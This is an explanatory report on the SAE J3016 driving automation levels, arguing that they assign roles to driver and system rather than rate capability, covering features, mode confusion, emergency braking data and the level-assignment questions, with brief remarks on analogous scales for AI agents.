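# Role Allocation Rather Than Capability in the SAE Driving Levels, and What It Means for AI Agent Scales

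## What the SAE driving levels describe

SAE J3016 is a technical standard that sorts the automation in road vehicles into six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the standard. Each level specifies which parts of driving the person does, which the system does, and who takes over when the system fails. Car makers, regulators and journalists now use the level numbers routinely, and people often mistake them for grades of how well a car drives itself.

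The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Most of its 41 pages are definitions, and the levels depend on a few of them.

### Where the levels came from

In 2013 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation that set out five levels. An SAE task force reviewed the report, discussed it with the institute and largely adopted its levels. The task force added a sixth level at the top for full automation, changed the names to match, and wrote supporting definitions.

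The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the three highest levels in detail and described the lower ones as points of reference. The second edition (SAE International, 2016) introduced the present title and extended the document to systems that perform only part of the driving. A third edition followed in June 2018. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the contents changed over the decade. The committee began with common technical terms, later gave more recognition to the human roles, and eventually included fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

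SAE wrote the fourth edition (April 2021) with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text as PAS 22736. It is still the current edition in late 2026, but a successor is being prepared. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project under the same title that began in August 2023, with a planned number that marks it as a committee draft. iTeh Standards lists the 2021 text as "to be revised", and in September 2026 the British standards body BSI listed the ISO document as current but under review. This report uses the April 2021 definitions, some of which may change.

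J3016's foreword describes use of the document as "entirely voluntary", and it contains no performance requirements. An engineer may correctly object that a feature is not Level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over, but it doesn't follow that the feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe", since the document contains nothing to comply with. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the responsible committee, called J3016 a convention that "could be other than it is" in an interview with SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), and defended it as comprehensive and coherent. That seems the right standard to hold it to, because a convention cannot be true or false, though it can be more or less useful and its lines can be well or badly placed.

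### The driving task

To say who does what, the committee first had to settle what there is to do. Its name for the work is the *dynamic driving task*, or driving task for short: everything a driver must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. steering
2. accelerating and braking
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
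4. carrying out that response
5. planning manoeuvres, such as when to change lanes
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others, with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The third and fourth subtasks, watching and responding, are together called "object and event detection and response", and much of the scale depends on them. A system can hold a car in its lane at a steady distance from the car ahead and still miss a mattress that has just slid off a truck, so somebody has to watch for such hazards.

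Following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour, the committee divides driving into three kinds of effort. Operational effort covers the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. Tactical effort covers decisions made in traffic, such as whether to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort covers decisions about whether to travel, when, where to and by what route. Only operational and tactical effort belong to the driving task. The list deliberately leaves out strategic decisions, which the committee treats as the user's own even where navigation software helps with them. In a ride-hailing fleet, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, but for purposes set by a human dispatcher or a company. "Full" automation at Level 5 therefore covers only the driving task, so a car that could take its passenger anywhere would still need somebody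 to tell it where to go.

### Fallback, and the conditions a system is built for

The *fallback* is the response when a driving system reaches its limits, either because something breaks in the system or elsewhere in the vehicle, or because the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for.

A person performing the fallback may take the wheel and drive on, or may stop the car if it is no longer fit to drive. When the system performs the fallback, it brings the vehicle to a stop. SAE International calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed and where, the vehicle might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help, or it might stop in its lane. "Minimal" has to mean the least risk available in the circumstances,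 which could still be high on a busy road.

The committee treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. Suppose a feature that handles all the driving in freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot negotiate. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around the wreckage. Now suppose a driverless vehicle malfunctions in a city centre. It turns on its flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. Both systems were performing the entire driving task until the trouble began, but the first is Level 3 and the second is Level 4 because the first is designed to rely on a person for the fallback.

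A feature's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its manufacturer designs it for. These can include the type of road, weather, time of day, speed, traffic density and geographical area. One of the committee's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

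### The six levels

These terms are enough to summarize the whole scale in one table. The scale covers only systems that do their part of the driving continuously, so emergency braking and other momentary interventions do not raise a car above Level 0.

| Level | Who controls motion (steering and speed) | Who watches and responds | Who performs the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
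| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, with the system doing either steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

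The table simplifies a little, because Level 1 and 2 systems do some monitoring, which they need in order to follow a lane or another car. But they cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to complete that part of the task and supervise the system throughout.

The largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, which Wendling described as a "very bright line". Her example was Super Cruise, the hands-free highway system from General Motors. It is a Level 2 feature because the person in the driver's seat must keep watching the road and be prepared to take over at any time, with or without a warning, for instance when another car cuts in. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes the test as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". By the standard's definitions, the person using Super Cruise is driving, even though the system steers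 and controls speed and it might well look to a passenger as if the car were driving itself.

At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must still be able to notice an alert, or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, and then take over. This person is called the *fallback-ready user*. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready. A Level 4 highway feature may still ask the person to resume driving as the freeway ends, which can make it look much like Level 3 from the driver's seat. According to the guide, however, a Level 3 user must respond to keep the trip safe, while a Level 4 user must respond only to reach the destination. If the Level 4 user has fallen asleep, the car stops by itself in a minimal risk condition.

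A Level 5 system can operate a vehicle on any road in its region, and in any road conditions, that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. A white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop it. A system that could drive throughout the United States would still count as Level 5 if its maker kept it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or commercial reasons.

Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 moves some work from the person to the system, but the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the operating conditions. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions are independent, and that the committee combined them into a single set of levels for simplicity. As a result, the level number alone does not fully describe a system at Levels 1 to 4. For example, a parking feature and a city taxi service can both be Level 4, and the operational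 design domain is needed to tell them apart.

Across the six levels, the person in the vehicle has only three roles: driver at Levels 0, 1 and 2, fallback-ready user at Level 3, and passenger at Levels 4 and 5.

### Roles, actors and the inattentive driver

The committee distinguishes three actors: the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle. The rest of the vehicle is a separate actor, even though it often shares processors and code with the automation, because brakes and tyres can also fail, and someone has to respond whether or not the automation is working properly. Only the user and the automation system divide the driving task between them, so the more of it the system performs, the less is left for the user. The rest of the vehicle also has a role, but that role doesn't change the user's.

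Each level describes the *roles* of these actors. A role is the part that the design gives someone, which may differ from what they actually do. The standard's example is a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then stops watching the road. This driver "still has the role of driver", the committee writes, "even while s/he is neglecting it". If roles followed behaviour, a car would rise a level whenever its driver looked at a phone, and there would be no way to state what the driver had failed to do.

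An example from Wendling shows how much the level depends on roles. A double-parked car blocks a driverless vehicle's lane, and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, so it signals a person in an operations centre. If the vehicle is designed for that person to drive it around the obstacle, using its cameras and a joystick, it is Level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4, though a bystander might see no difference.

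A role is the part a designer expects a person or system to play, whether or not they play it well. Capability is what a system can do under given conditions and how reliably it can do it.

The same distinction applies to an *AI agent*, which is software that uses an AI model to take a series of actions toward a user's goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or arranging a trip. Agents also divide work with people. Someone has to notice when the agent goes wrong, and someone has to take over when it cannot continue. Measuring the agent's skill does not tell us who has each role. What would a scale for AI agents look like if it recorded these roles, as the driving levels do?

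Such a scale would need counterparts for the terms above, and some will be harder to find than others. The driving task has an agreed list of subtasks, while an agent's work may be almost anything that people do with a computer. The minimal risk condition may be the hardest to carry over. A car parked on the shoulder has mostly stopped being dangerous, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records between databases may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

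## Choosing what to classify: the engaged feature, not the whole vehicle

SAE International assigns levels to *features* rather than to whole cars. A feature is one function of a driving automation system, with its own operational design domain. People who talk about "a Level 2 car" are classifying the vehicle instead, perhaps without noticing. One car can have features at different levels, so the level at any moment depends on which feature the person has switched on. If none is on, the car is at Level 0, whatever hardware it has.

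A car with several features cannot have one fixed level, because the division of work between person and system can change when the driver presses a button. Classifying an AI agent that can either ask before each step or work unattended involves the same choice, between classifying the whole agent and classifying the mode in use.

The committee uses the term *usage specification* for a level combined with an operational design domain, such as "Level 3, in heavy traffic on designated freeways." Two cruise control features can share a level but have different usage specifications if one works at all speeds and the other only at high speeds.

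A feature has one level and one operational design domain, which can combine several conditions. For example, a domain might be limited to daylight, dry roads and speeds below 60 km/h, and the feature works as designed only when all three hold. A brand name therefore doesn't reliably identify a single feature. If a carmaker's "Highway Pilot" lets the driver look away in traffic jams but requires them to watch the road at higher speeds, the product contains two features.

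### How much of a trip a feature covers

SAE International also sorts features by how much of a journey they can handle. A *manoeuvre-based feature* does one narrow job, such as parallel parking. A parking feature is Level 1 if it only steers while the driver works the pedals, and Level 2 if it steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. A feature that overtakes a slower car on a highway without supervision is also manoeuvre-based, but it is Level 3.

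A *sub-trip feature* handles a longer stretch, but a person still has to drive for at least part of every trip. Adaptive cruise control and traffic-jam features are examples. Level 4 valet parking, in which the car finds its own space, is another, because somebody has to drive the car to the car park first. A *full-trip feature* operates the vehicle from origin to destination, as in a driverless taxi service.

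The type of feature indicates whether the user needs to be able to drive, which the level does not. Someone without a licence can use a driverless taxi but has no use for valet parking.

### An hour at five levels

The committee gives the example of a car with four features at different levels: adaptive cruise control (Level 1), highway driving assistance (Level 2), a freeway traffic-jam feature (Level 3) and valet parking (Level 4). Suppose a commuter takes such a car to work. The minutes below are invented.

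| Minutes | Feature switched on | Level | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | 0 | Driver |
| 9–16 | Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Driver, steering and supervising |
| 16–36 | Highway assistance | 2 | Driver, supervising |
| 36–50 | Traffic-jam feature | 3 | Fallback-ready user |
| 50–56 | None | 0 | Driver |
| 56–60 | Valet parking | 4 | Dispatcher, outside the car |

At minute 16 she can rest her hands and feet, but her role doesn't change because she still has to watch the road. Her role changes at minute 36, when the freeway becomes congested and she switches on the traffic-jam feature. She can then answer her email, as long as she would notice an alert. At minute 50 the traffic clears and the car leaves the feature's domain. The system issues a *request to intervene*, an alert to take over promptly, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she does so.

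She drives to the car park, gets out and sends the car off to find a space. Because she is no longer in the car, the committee calls her a *driverless operation dispatcher* rather than a passenger. A dispatcher is a person who puts a vehicle into service with nobody driving it.

The level changed five times in the hour, and her role changed three times. The label "a Level 4 car" refers to the car's highest level, which was engaged for four minutes while she was outside the car. She was the driver for 42 minutes. If she had believed the label and started reading at minute 20, nobody would have been watching the road.

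The committee recommends calling a car that has a Level 3 feature "Level 3 ADS-equipped" and a car that is using one "Level 3 ADS-operated". ADS stands for automated driving system, the collective name for systems at Levels 3 to 5. Journalists avoid these awkward phrases, but the commuter needs to know whether the car is using the feature or only has it.

### Where vehicle and feature coincide

The shortcut is mostly harmless for an *ADS-dedicated vehicle*, which is designed for driverless operation on every trip. Such a vehicle, for example a university campus shuttle, may have no steering wheel or pedals. A person may still drive it occasionally, such as in a depot or after a breakdown, but in normal service it has only one way of operating, so its level and its feature's level are effectively the same.

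Even so, the word "driverless" does not identify the level. Earlier editions limited dedicated vehicles to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows Level 3, with a remote person as the fallback-ready user.

The shortcut fails once a vehicle also has working controls for a driver. The committee calls a vehicle that can make whole trips with or without a driver a *dual-mode vehicle*. It might operate at Level 5 on Monday and at Level 0 on Tuesday, when its owner chooses to drive. The commuter's car is a *conventional vehicle* despite its Level 4 parking, because every trip needs a driver for some of the way. The committee concedes that this name may be "counterintuitive".

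### The case for labelling the vehicle

People buy, insure and register whole cars, though, so there is a reasonable case for labeling the whole car. A buyer comparing two models would like a single number for each. An insurer has to price a policy without knowing which feature will be on at any given moment. A registration office needs an entry that stays true while the car is parked. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a report on a driving-simulator study, says that the levels help regulators and manufacturers classify vehicles but have limited practical value for drivers, who can change the level at will by turning features on and off.

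Some of these needs do call for a fact about the vehicle, but a level is not the right one to record. *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts vehicles into two types, those you can drive and those you can't. This simple and fairly stable distinction probably covers most of what a registration office would want to record. An insurer would learn more from a list of usage specifications than from a single level, though the form would be longer.

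*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, which Tellis presented for Ford, describes a unit between the single feature and the whole vehicle. A research consortium of six carmakers applied levels to the set of all functions that a driver can engage at the same time. This works well for a car that has separate buttons for adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Each function is Level 1 by itself, but with both on, the system controls steering and speed together, which is the Level 2 division of work. The consortium could reach that answer without defining "feature". Read literally, however, the rule covers what a driver *can* switch on, so someone using only the cruise control would get a Level 2 label while doing all her own steering. SAE's unit seems better for stating a person's role at a given moment.

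A single level for the whole vehicle hides the conditions in which each feature works as well as the driver's changing role, as the BMW 7 Series shows. BMW's *Road to autonomous driving* announced the first approval for a car combining a Level 2 and a Level 3 system, and the combination was on sale in Germany until early 2026. The Level 2 feature, Highway Assistant, works at up to 130 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for long periods but must keep watching the road, which BMW checks with a camera. The Level 3 feature, Personal Pilot, works at up to 60 km/h. Drivers may read, write messages or stream videos, as long as they can take over within a few seconds when prompted. BMWBlog adds that Personal Pilot does not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C.

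"A Level 3 car" would have been a bad description of the 7 Series. Personal Pilot was a €6,000 option available only in Germany, so not every 7 Series had it. A car's features could also change after purchase, because BMW let existing Personal Pilot owners add Highway Assistant for free from August 2024. electrive reported in *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) that BMW would drop Personal Pilot with the facelift due in late April, which BMW confirmed in March.

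The Mercedes-Benz S-Class would have been even harder to label with a single level. According to Bosch's *World first*, certain versions of the S-Class and the electric EQS were approved for Level 4 driverless parking, initially in one garage, P6 at Stuttgart Airport. WardsAuto reports that in the United States the same model offered a Level 3 feature that worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph.

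Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE* (2026), a factsheet on the company's current assistance systems, describes each one separately and gives no SAE levels. Some of the systems are paid extras with a limited term, so a car can lose a function when the term ends.

### Mode confusion

A car with several features can give its driver several roles, and she has to know which one she currently has. *Mode confusion* means mistaking which mode is active or, as Mohammad and colleagues add, overlooking a mode entirely. Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is more dangerous than the reverse, because the driver stops watching the road when nobody else is watching it. If she mistakes Level 3 for Level 2, she watches the road when she doesn't have to. Both mistakes were possible in the 7 Series, because under BMW's stated limits either feature could have been on at 50 km/h on a motorway.

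Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed sixteen drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg, all of whom commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control. The test car, a modified Volvo, offered manual driving, Level 2 and what seemed to be Level 3, though a driver hidden in the back seat took over whenever a participant switched Level 3 on. The researchers explained both systems beforehand, including the need to keep hands on the wheel in Level 2. Each participant drove for about 20 minutes in each direction, with Level 3 available for about eight of those minutes.

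Five of the sixteen drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. Three kept their hands on it in Level 3, and one of these was still trying "to figure out the difference between the two different systems". Three others accidentally turned Level 2 off by pressing a pedal and did not understand why it had stopped.

Three drivers were unsure which mode the car was in after their first take-over from Level 3. Two of them had expected it to drop back to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had returned to manual driving. The commuter faces the same change at minute 50. If she expects highway assistance to resume, she may relax her grip when nothing else is steering.

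The eleven hands-off episodes are weaker evidence of mode confusion than they look. In two of them, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test the system. Kim and colleagues accept that some drivers may have been experimenting or may have misunderstood the instructions. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions the practice of inferring mode confusion from behaviour that doesn't suit the mode. A driver can know that she is in Level 2 and still let go of the wheel. The evidence of confusion after take-overs is more convincing because it draws on what drivers told the researchers.

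Sixteen people are too few to establish how common these errors are. Every participant had both levels, so the trial could not show whether a car with only one would have produced fewer errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that made this comparison. Drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between partial and conditional automation than when they had only partial automation.

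In the Gothenburg study, each participant drove with two displays, one redesigned to make the driver's current responsibilities more explicit. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports that errors persisted with both displays and attributes many of them to beliefs about automation that drivers brought with them. Seven of the eleven hands-off episodes happened with the redesigned display, as did all three cases of confusion after a take-over. These numbers are too small to show that the redesign made things worse, but they provide no evidence that it solved the problem.

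*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of American regulators' use of the levels, places part of the blame on SAE's definitions. It argues that because one system may deliver features at several levels, drivers have more vehicle states to keep track of. The burden is real, but it comes from the cars. BMW could have sold the same two features under any labels, and calling the whole 7 Series "Level 3" would have described the driver's two roles less accurately without changing them. The objection is stronger against carmakers that put both roles on the same stretch of motorway. BMW dropped Personal Pilot because it was expensive and few customers wanted it, but the change also gave 7 Series drivers one fewer role to keep track of.

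## Leaving out systems that intervene only for a moment

SAE International's driving levels exclude useful systems that intervene only for a moment, even though these systems can change the car's motion without a command from the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back when it drifts toward the edge of its lane.

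A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part or all of the driving task on a *sustained* basis. This test comes before any question about who watches the road or performs the fallback.

### What counts as sustained

The committee defines sustained operation as performing part or all of the driving task "both between and across external events". External events are situations on the road that call for a response, such as other vehicles, lane markings or traffic signs. To count as sustained, a feature must respond to these events and keep doing its share of the driving between them.

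| System | Responds to events | Keeps working between events | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Yes | No | 0 |
| Lane keeping assistance | Yes | No | 0 |
| Conventional cruise control | No | Yes | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Lane centring | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it does nothing between emergencies. On most trips it never acts, and the driver has to control her speed just as she would without it. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from the carmakers' consortium that applied levels to sets of functions, also excludes functions that intervene only for specific events, such as a loss of stability or an imminent collision, because they "do not change the role of the driver". A filter that blocks single actions by an AI agent would not count as automation for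 the same reason, since the user still has to supervise everything else.

Conventional cruise control is excluded for the opposite reason. It can hold a set speed for hours, but if the car ahead slows down, it keeps going until the driver brakes. To count as "sustained", a system must respond to such events as well as keep running between them.

The reason for excluding conventional cruise control is less obvious than the reason for excluding emergency braking. Conventional cruise control lets a driver rest her right foot for an hour, which looks like a change in her work, and she has to watch the road with adaptive cruise control too. But with conventional cruise control she has to deal with every slower car ahead, while adaptive cruise control deals with most of them and she steps in when it misjudges one. That is a small but real transfer of work, so the line between the two systems seems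 reasonably placed, though a committee more interested in fatigue might have counted conventional cruise control as driving automation too.

### Three principles of operation

Systems that fail the screening can still be very different from one another. In 2020 Shi, Gasser and colleagues, in *The Principles of Operation Framework*, proposed a wider classification that covers them as well. SAE International cites it to show where the levels fit:

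- **Principle A, informing and warning.** The system tells the driver something, for example that she is leaving her lane. It affects the car's motion only if she acts.
- **Principle B, sustained automation.** The system performs part or all of the driving task continuously. Levels 1 to 5 divide up this group and no other.
- **Principle C, momentary intervention.** The system acts on the car's motion briefly to avoid or soften a crash.

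A single product can combine these. Emergency braking that sounds an alarm before it brakes uses both A and C.

The framework comes largely from BASt, the German institute whose levels SAE adopted. *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, an earlier paper by Gasser, Frey and colleagues, explains why the institute wanted it. People had tried to fit emergency braking and similar functions into the existing levels, usually at Level 1, which made no sense because these functions work only intermittently. The paper therefore proposes a separate set of levels for Principle C.

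These levels depend partly on the type of hazard. A hazard is *abstract* when the driver isn't doing what the situation requires but no collision is imminent, for example when she drifts out of her lane. It is *concrete* when a collision is imminent, which usually leaves her too little time to prevent it. The Greek letters show how much the system does.

| Level | Abstract hazard | Concrete hazard |
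|---|---|---|
| α: supports the driver | Corrects the steering as the car leaves its lane | Adds brake pressure after the driver starts braking |
| β: acts in the driver's place | Slows and steers the car of an incapacitated driver, relying on other road users to cooperate | Brakes automatically before a collision |
| γ: takes complete control | Drives until it reaches a satisfactory minimal risk condition | Resolves the emergency and manages the handover back to the driver |

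Neither scheme gives stability control a level above 0, but their reasons differ. Gasser and colleagues leave it out of their classification because it keeps the car stable rather than choosing its path, and because it senses the road only indirectly. SAE International treats it as another momentary intervention.

### Emergency braking at Levels 3 to 5

At Levels 1 and 2, emergency braking remains a separate safety system alongside whatever features the driver has switched on. From Level 3 upward, it is part of the automated driving system, because that system performs the entire driving task and SAE International includes urgent responses to other road users in its normal operation. A feature that relied on the person to make emergency stops could not be Level 3, because it would not be performing the entire task.

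Suppose the commuter is driving with no feature engaged at minute 5 when another car cuts in front of her and she fails to brake. The emergency braking system then brakes to compensate for her mistake. If a car cuts in at minute 40, the traffic-jam feature has to brake because it is doing the driving. She might feel the same jolt both times, and the car might use the same sensors and brakes. On a vehicle designed only for driverless operation, emergency braking is not a standalone feature.

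### Two borderline cases

Lane keeping assistance and lane centring have similar names and both steer, but only lane centring counts as driving automation under the SAE levels. Lane keeping assistance corrects the car's path only when the car approaches or crosses a lane marking, and the driver does all the steering in between. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car's position, so it is a Level 1 feature, and the driver's role changes from steering to supervising the steering.

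A lane keeping system that corrects the car very often could feel much like lane centring, and product names won't always distinguish them. The system is momentary if the manufacturer expects the driver to steer between corrections, even if it makes frequent corrections on a winding road.

The other difficult case is a Level 2 feature, found in some cars, that brakes the car to a halt when the driver no longer shows any sign of supervising. The feature might seem to deserve Level 4 because the system appears to perform the fallback.

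SAE International keeps the feature at Level 2. It compares the feature's stop to a *failure mitigation strategy*, the last-resort stop that a vehicle may make if, for example, a Level 3 user ignores a request to intervene. SAE reserves that term for vehicles with Level 3 to 5 features, and even in those vehicles it treats the stop as separate from the fallback.

The driver's role shows more clearly than the word "sustained" why an emergency stop doesn't raise a feature's level. The stop can take a while, and the car may steer, brake and follow lane markings throughout, so it could arguably be called sustained. But the design still requires the driver to supervise, and the car stops only because she has failed to do so. If the stop raised the level, a carmaker could turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 one by adding it, and drivers would have a reason to think they could go to sleep.

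Gasser and colleagues reach a similar result by classifying such functions under Principle C. Their most demanding type, γ, covers abstract hazards and controls the car much as a Level 4 or 5 system would. They distinguish it by its purpose, which is to reach a safe state when the system detects that the driver is unavailable, so a driver cannot plan a journey that relies on it.

### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

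Level 0 systems such as emergency braking can prevent many crashes. The largest recent studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

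The researchers did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they used *quasi-induced exposure*, a method that compares two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the one in front, but should have little effect on how often other drivers hit it from behind. The number of crashes of the second kind is therefore a rough measure of how much time a group of cars spends in traffic.

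Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 510 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of front collisions to rear collisions falls from 1 to 0.51, a reduction of 49%. If the second group drove twice as far, both its counts would double and the ratio would stay the same. The actual analysis also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

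*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a follow-up from PARTS, used the same data to examine injuries. Emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3% (95% confidence interval 53.8 to 56.8) and those with fatal or serious injuries by 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9). The reduction was smaller for the worst crashes, possibly because some involved very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle.

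These estimates measure emergency braking and forward collision warning together, because every vehicle with emergency braking also had the warning. This doesn't affect the argument about Level 0, since warnings have no level either. PARTS knew which systems each vehicle left the factory with, but not whether they were on when it crashed. Sudden automatic braking might also cause more vehicles to be hit from behind, which would make the benefit look too large. Even if it raised those crashes by 10%, the true reduction in the example above would still be about 44%.

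Pedestrian emergency braking had a much smaller benefit, reducing injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

The study also allows a comparison across the Level 0 boundary. Vehicles with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which they left the road. Vehicles that also had lane centring, which does count as driving automation, had 4.4% fewer. The difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error. For fatal or serious crashes, only the vehicles with lane centring showed a statistically significant reduction, of 12%, but the interval was wide, from 0.9% to 21.2%. Drivers use lane systems less than the other features, so the study cannot show how much lane centring helps when it is on. Still, it gives little reason to expect a car to be much safer at Level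 1 than at Level 0.

### The objection that the levels hide safety systems

Given these results, it seems odd that a car with emergency braking and a car without it can both be Level 0. A buyer who reads the levels as safety scores would learn nothing about one of the most effective systems on the market, and a regulator who thought only in terms of levels might neglect it. Gasser and colleagues criticized the levels their own institute had pioneered for the "absence of visibility" of functions that matter so much for safety.

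A level describes who is driving, and emergency braking doesn't change that. Giving it a level above 0 could suggest to drivers that they can leave some of the braking to the car, which would be dangerous. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports on tests of four 2026 models at intersections by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Their emergency braking prevented collisions in standardised scenarios, but three of the four failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path.

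Drivers can rely too much on systems that do take over part of their work. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes.

Regulators have dealt with emergency braking without a level for it. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. A federal rule issued in 2024 also sets performance requirements, which manufacturers must meet by September 2029, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* set out a proposed extension in November 2026. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic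 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes tests in which cars must intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary, especially as the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

The objection is stronger for buyers, who may see a level in an advertisement and never read a federal rule. From a second scale for momentary systems, they could at least learn what kind of intervention a car can make, but not how well it works, because all four cars in AAA's tests would get the same β for automatic braking. Test-based ratings are better suited to comparing performance. Axios reports that changes to NHTSA's five-star ratings, intended to speed the adoption of many crash-prevention technologies, take effect with the 2027 model year.

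## Assigning a level from the roles the designer intends

The test of sustained operation is the first of five yes-or-no questions that give a feature its level. SAE International words them in terms of what the system does. Tellis presents a version for designers in which the third and fourth questions ask what the driver has to do:

1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects and events? If not, it is Level 0.
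2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when something goes wrong? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only in limited conditions? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, Level 5.

The order of the questions matters because the designer stops at the first answer that settles the level. A feature that steered and watched the road flawlessly but left braking and acceleration to the driver would be Level 1, because the designer would stop before question 3.

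### Four features, step by step

Adaptive cruise control continuously adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The driver still steers, so the answer to question 2 is no, and the feature is Level 1.

A hands-free highway feature such as Super Cruise controls both steering and speed, but it is classified as Level 2 at question 3 because the driver must watch the road. None of the questions is about the driver's hands. The driver doesn't even have to be in the car. SAE International describes a Level 2 parking feature that works while the driver stands outside and holds down a button on the key fob. She is still the driver because she must watch for obstacles, such as a dog walking into the car's path, and let go of the button if she sees one.

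The commuter's traffic-jam feature needs no supervision, so the designer moves on to question 4. The feature relies on the commuter to take over when the traffic clears or a sensor fails, which makes it Level 3.

Tellis describes three versions of a traffic-jam feature to show how much depends on questions 3 and 4. In each, the car encounters something the feature was not built to handle, such as debris that has fallen from a truck. The Level 2 version need not recognise the debris, because that is the driver's job. The Level 3 version must detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a driver who wasn't watching to take over. The Level 4 version must find a safe place to stop, and it keeps control if handing over would be dangerous.

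A driverless taxi needs neither a supervisor nor a person to take over, so only question 5 remains. If it operates only in one city, it is Level 4. Removing the steering wheel would not make it Level 5, because question 5 is about where and when the taxi can operate.

### Why nobody can measure a level

SAE International notes that the information needed to answer these questions "cannot be empirically derived". A test drive can show whether a car is steering itself, but it doesn't reveal what the designer expects of the person, which is what questions 3 and 4 ask about. If an engineer watches a car drive through traffic for an hour without a mistake, the feature could be Level 2, 3 or 4. Seeing a failure might not identify the level either, because a car that fails to stop safely may have a Level 3 feature that was relying on its user, or a Level 4 feature that malfunctioned.

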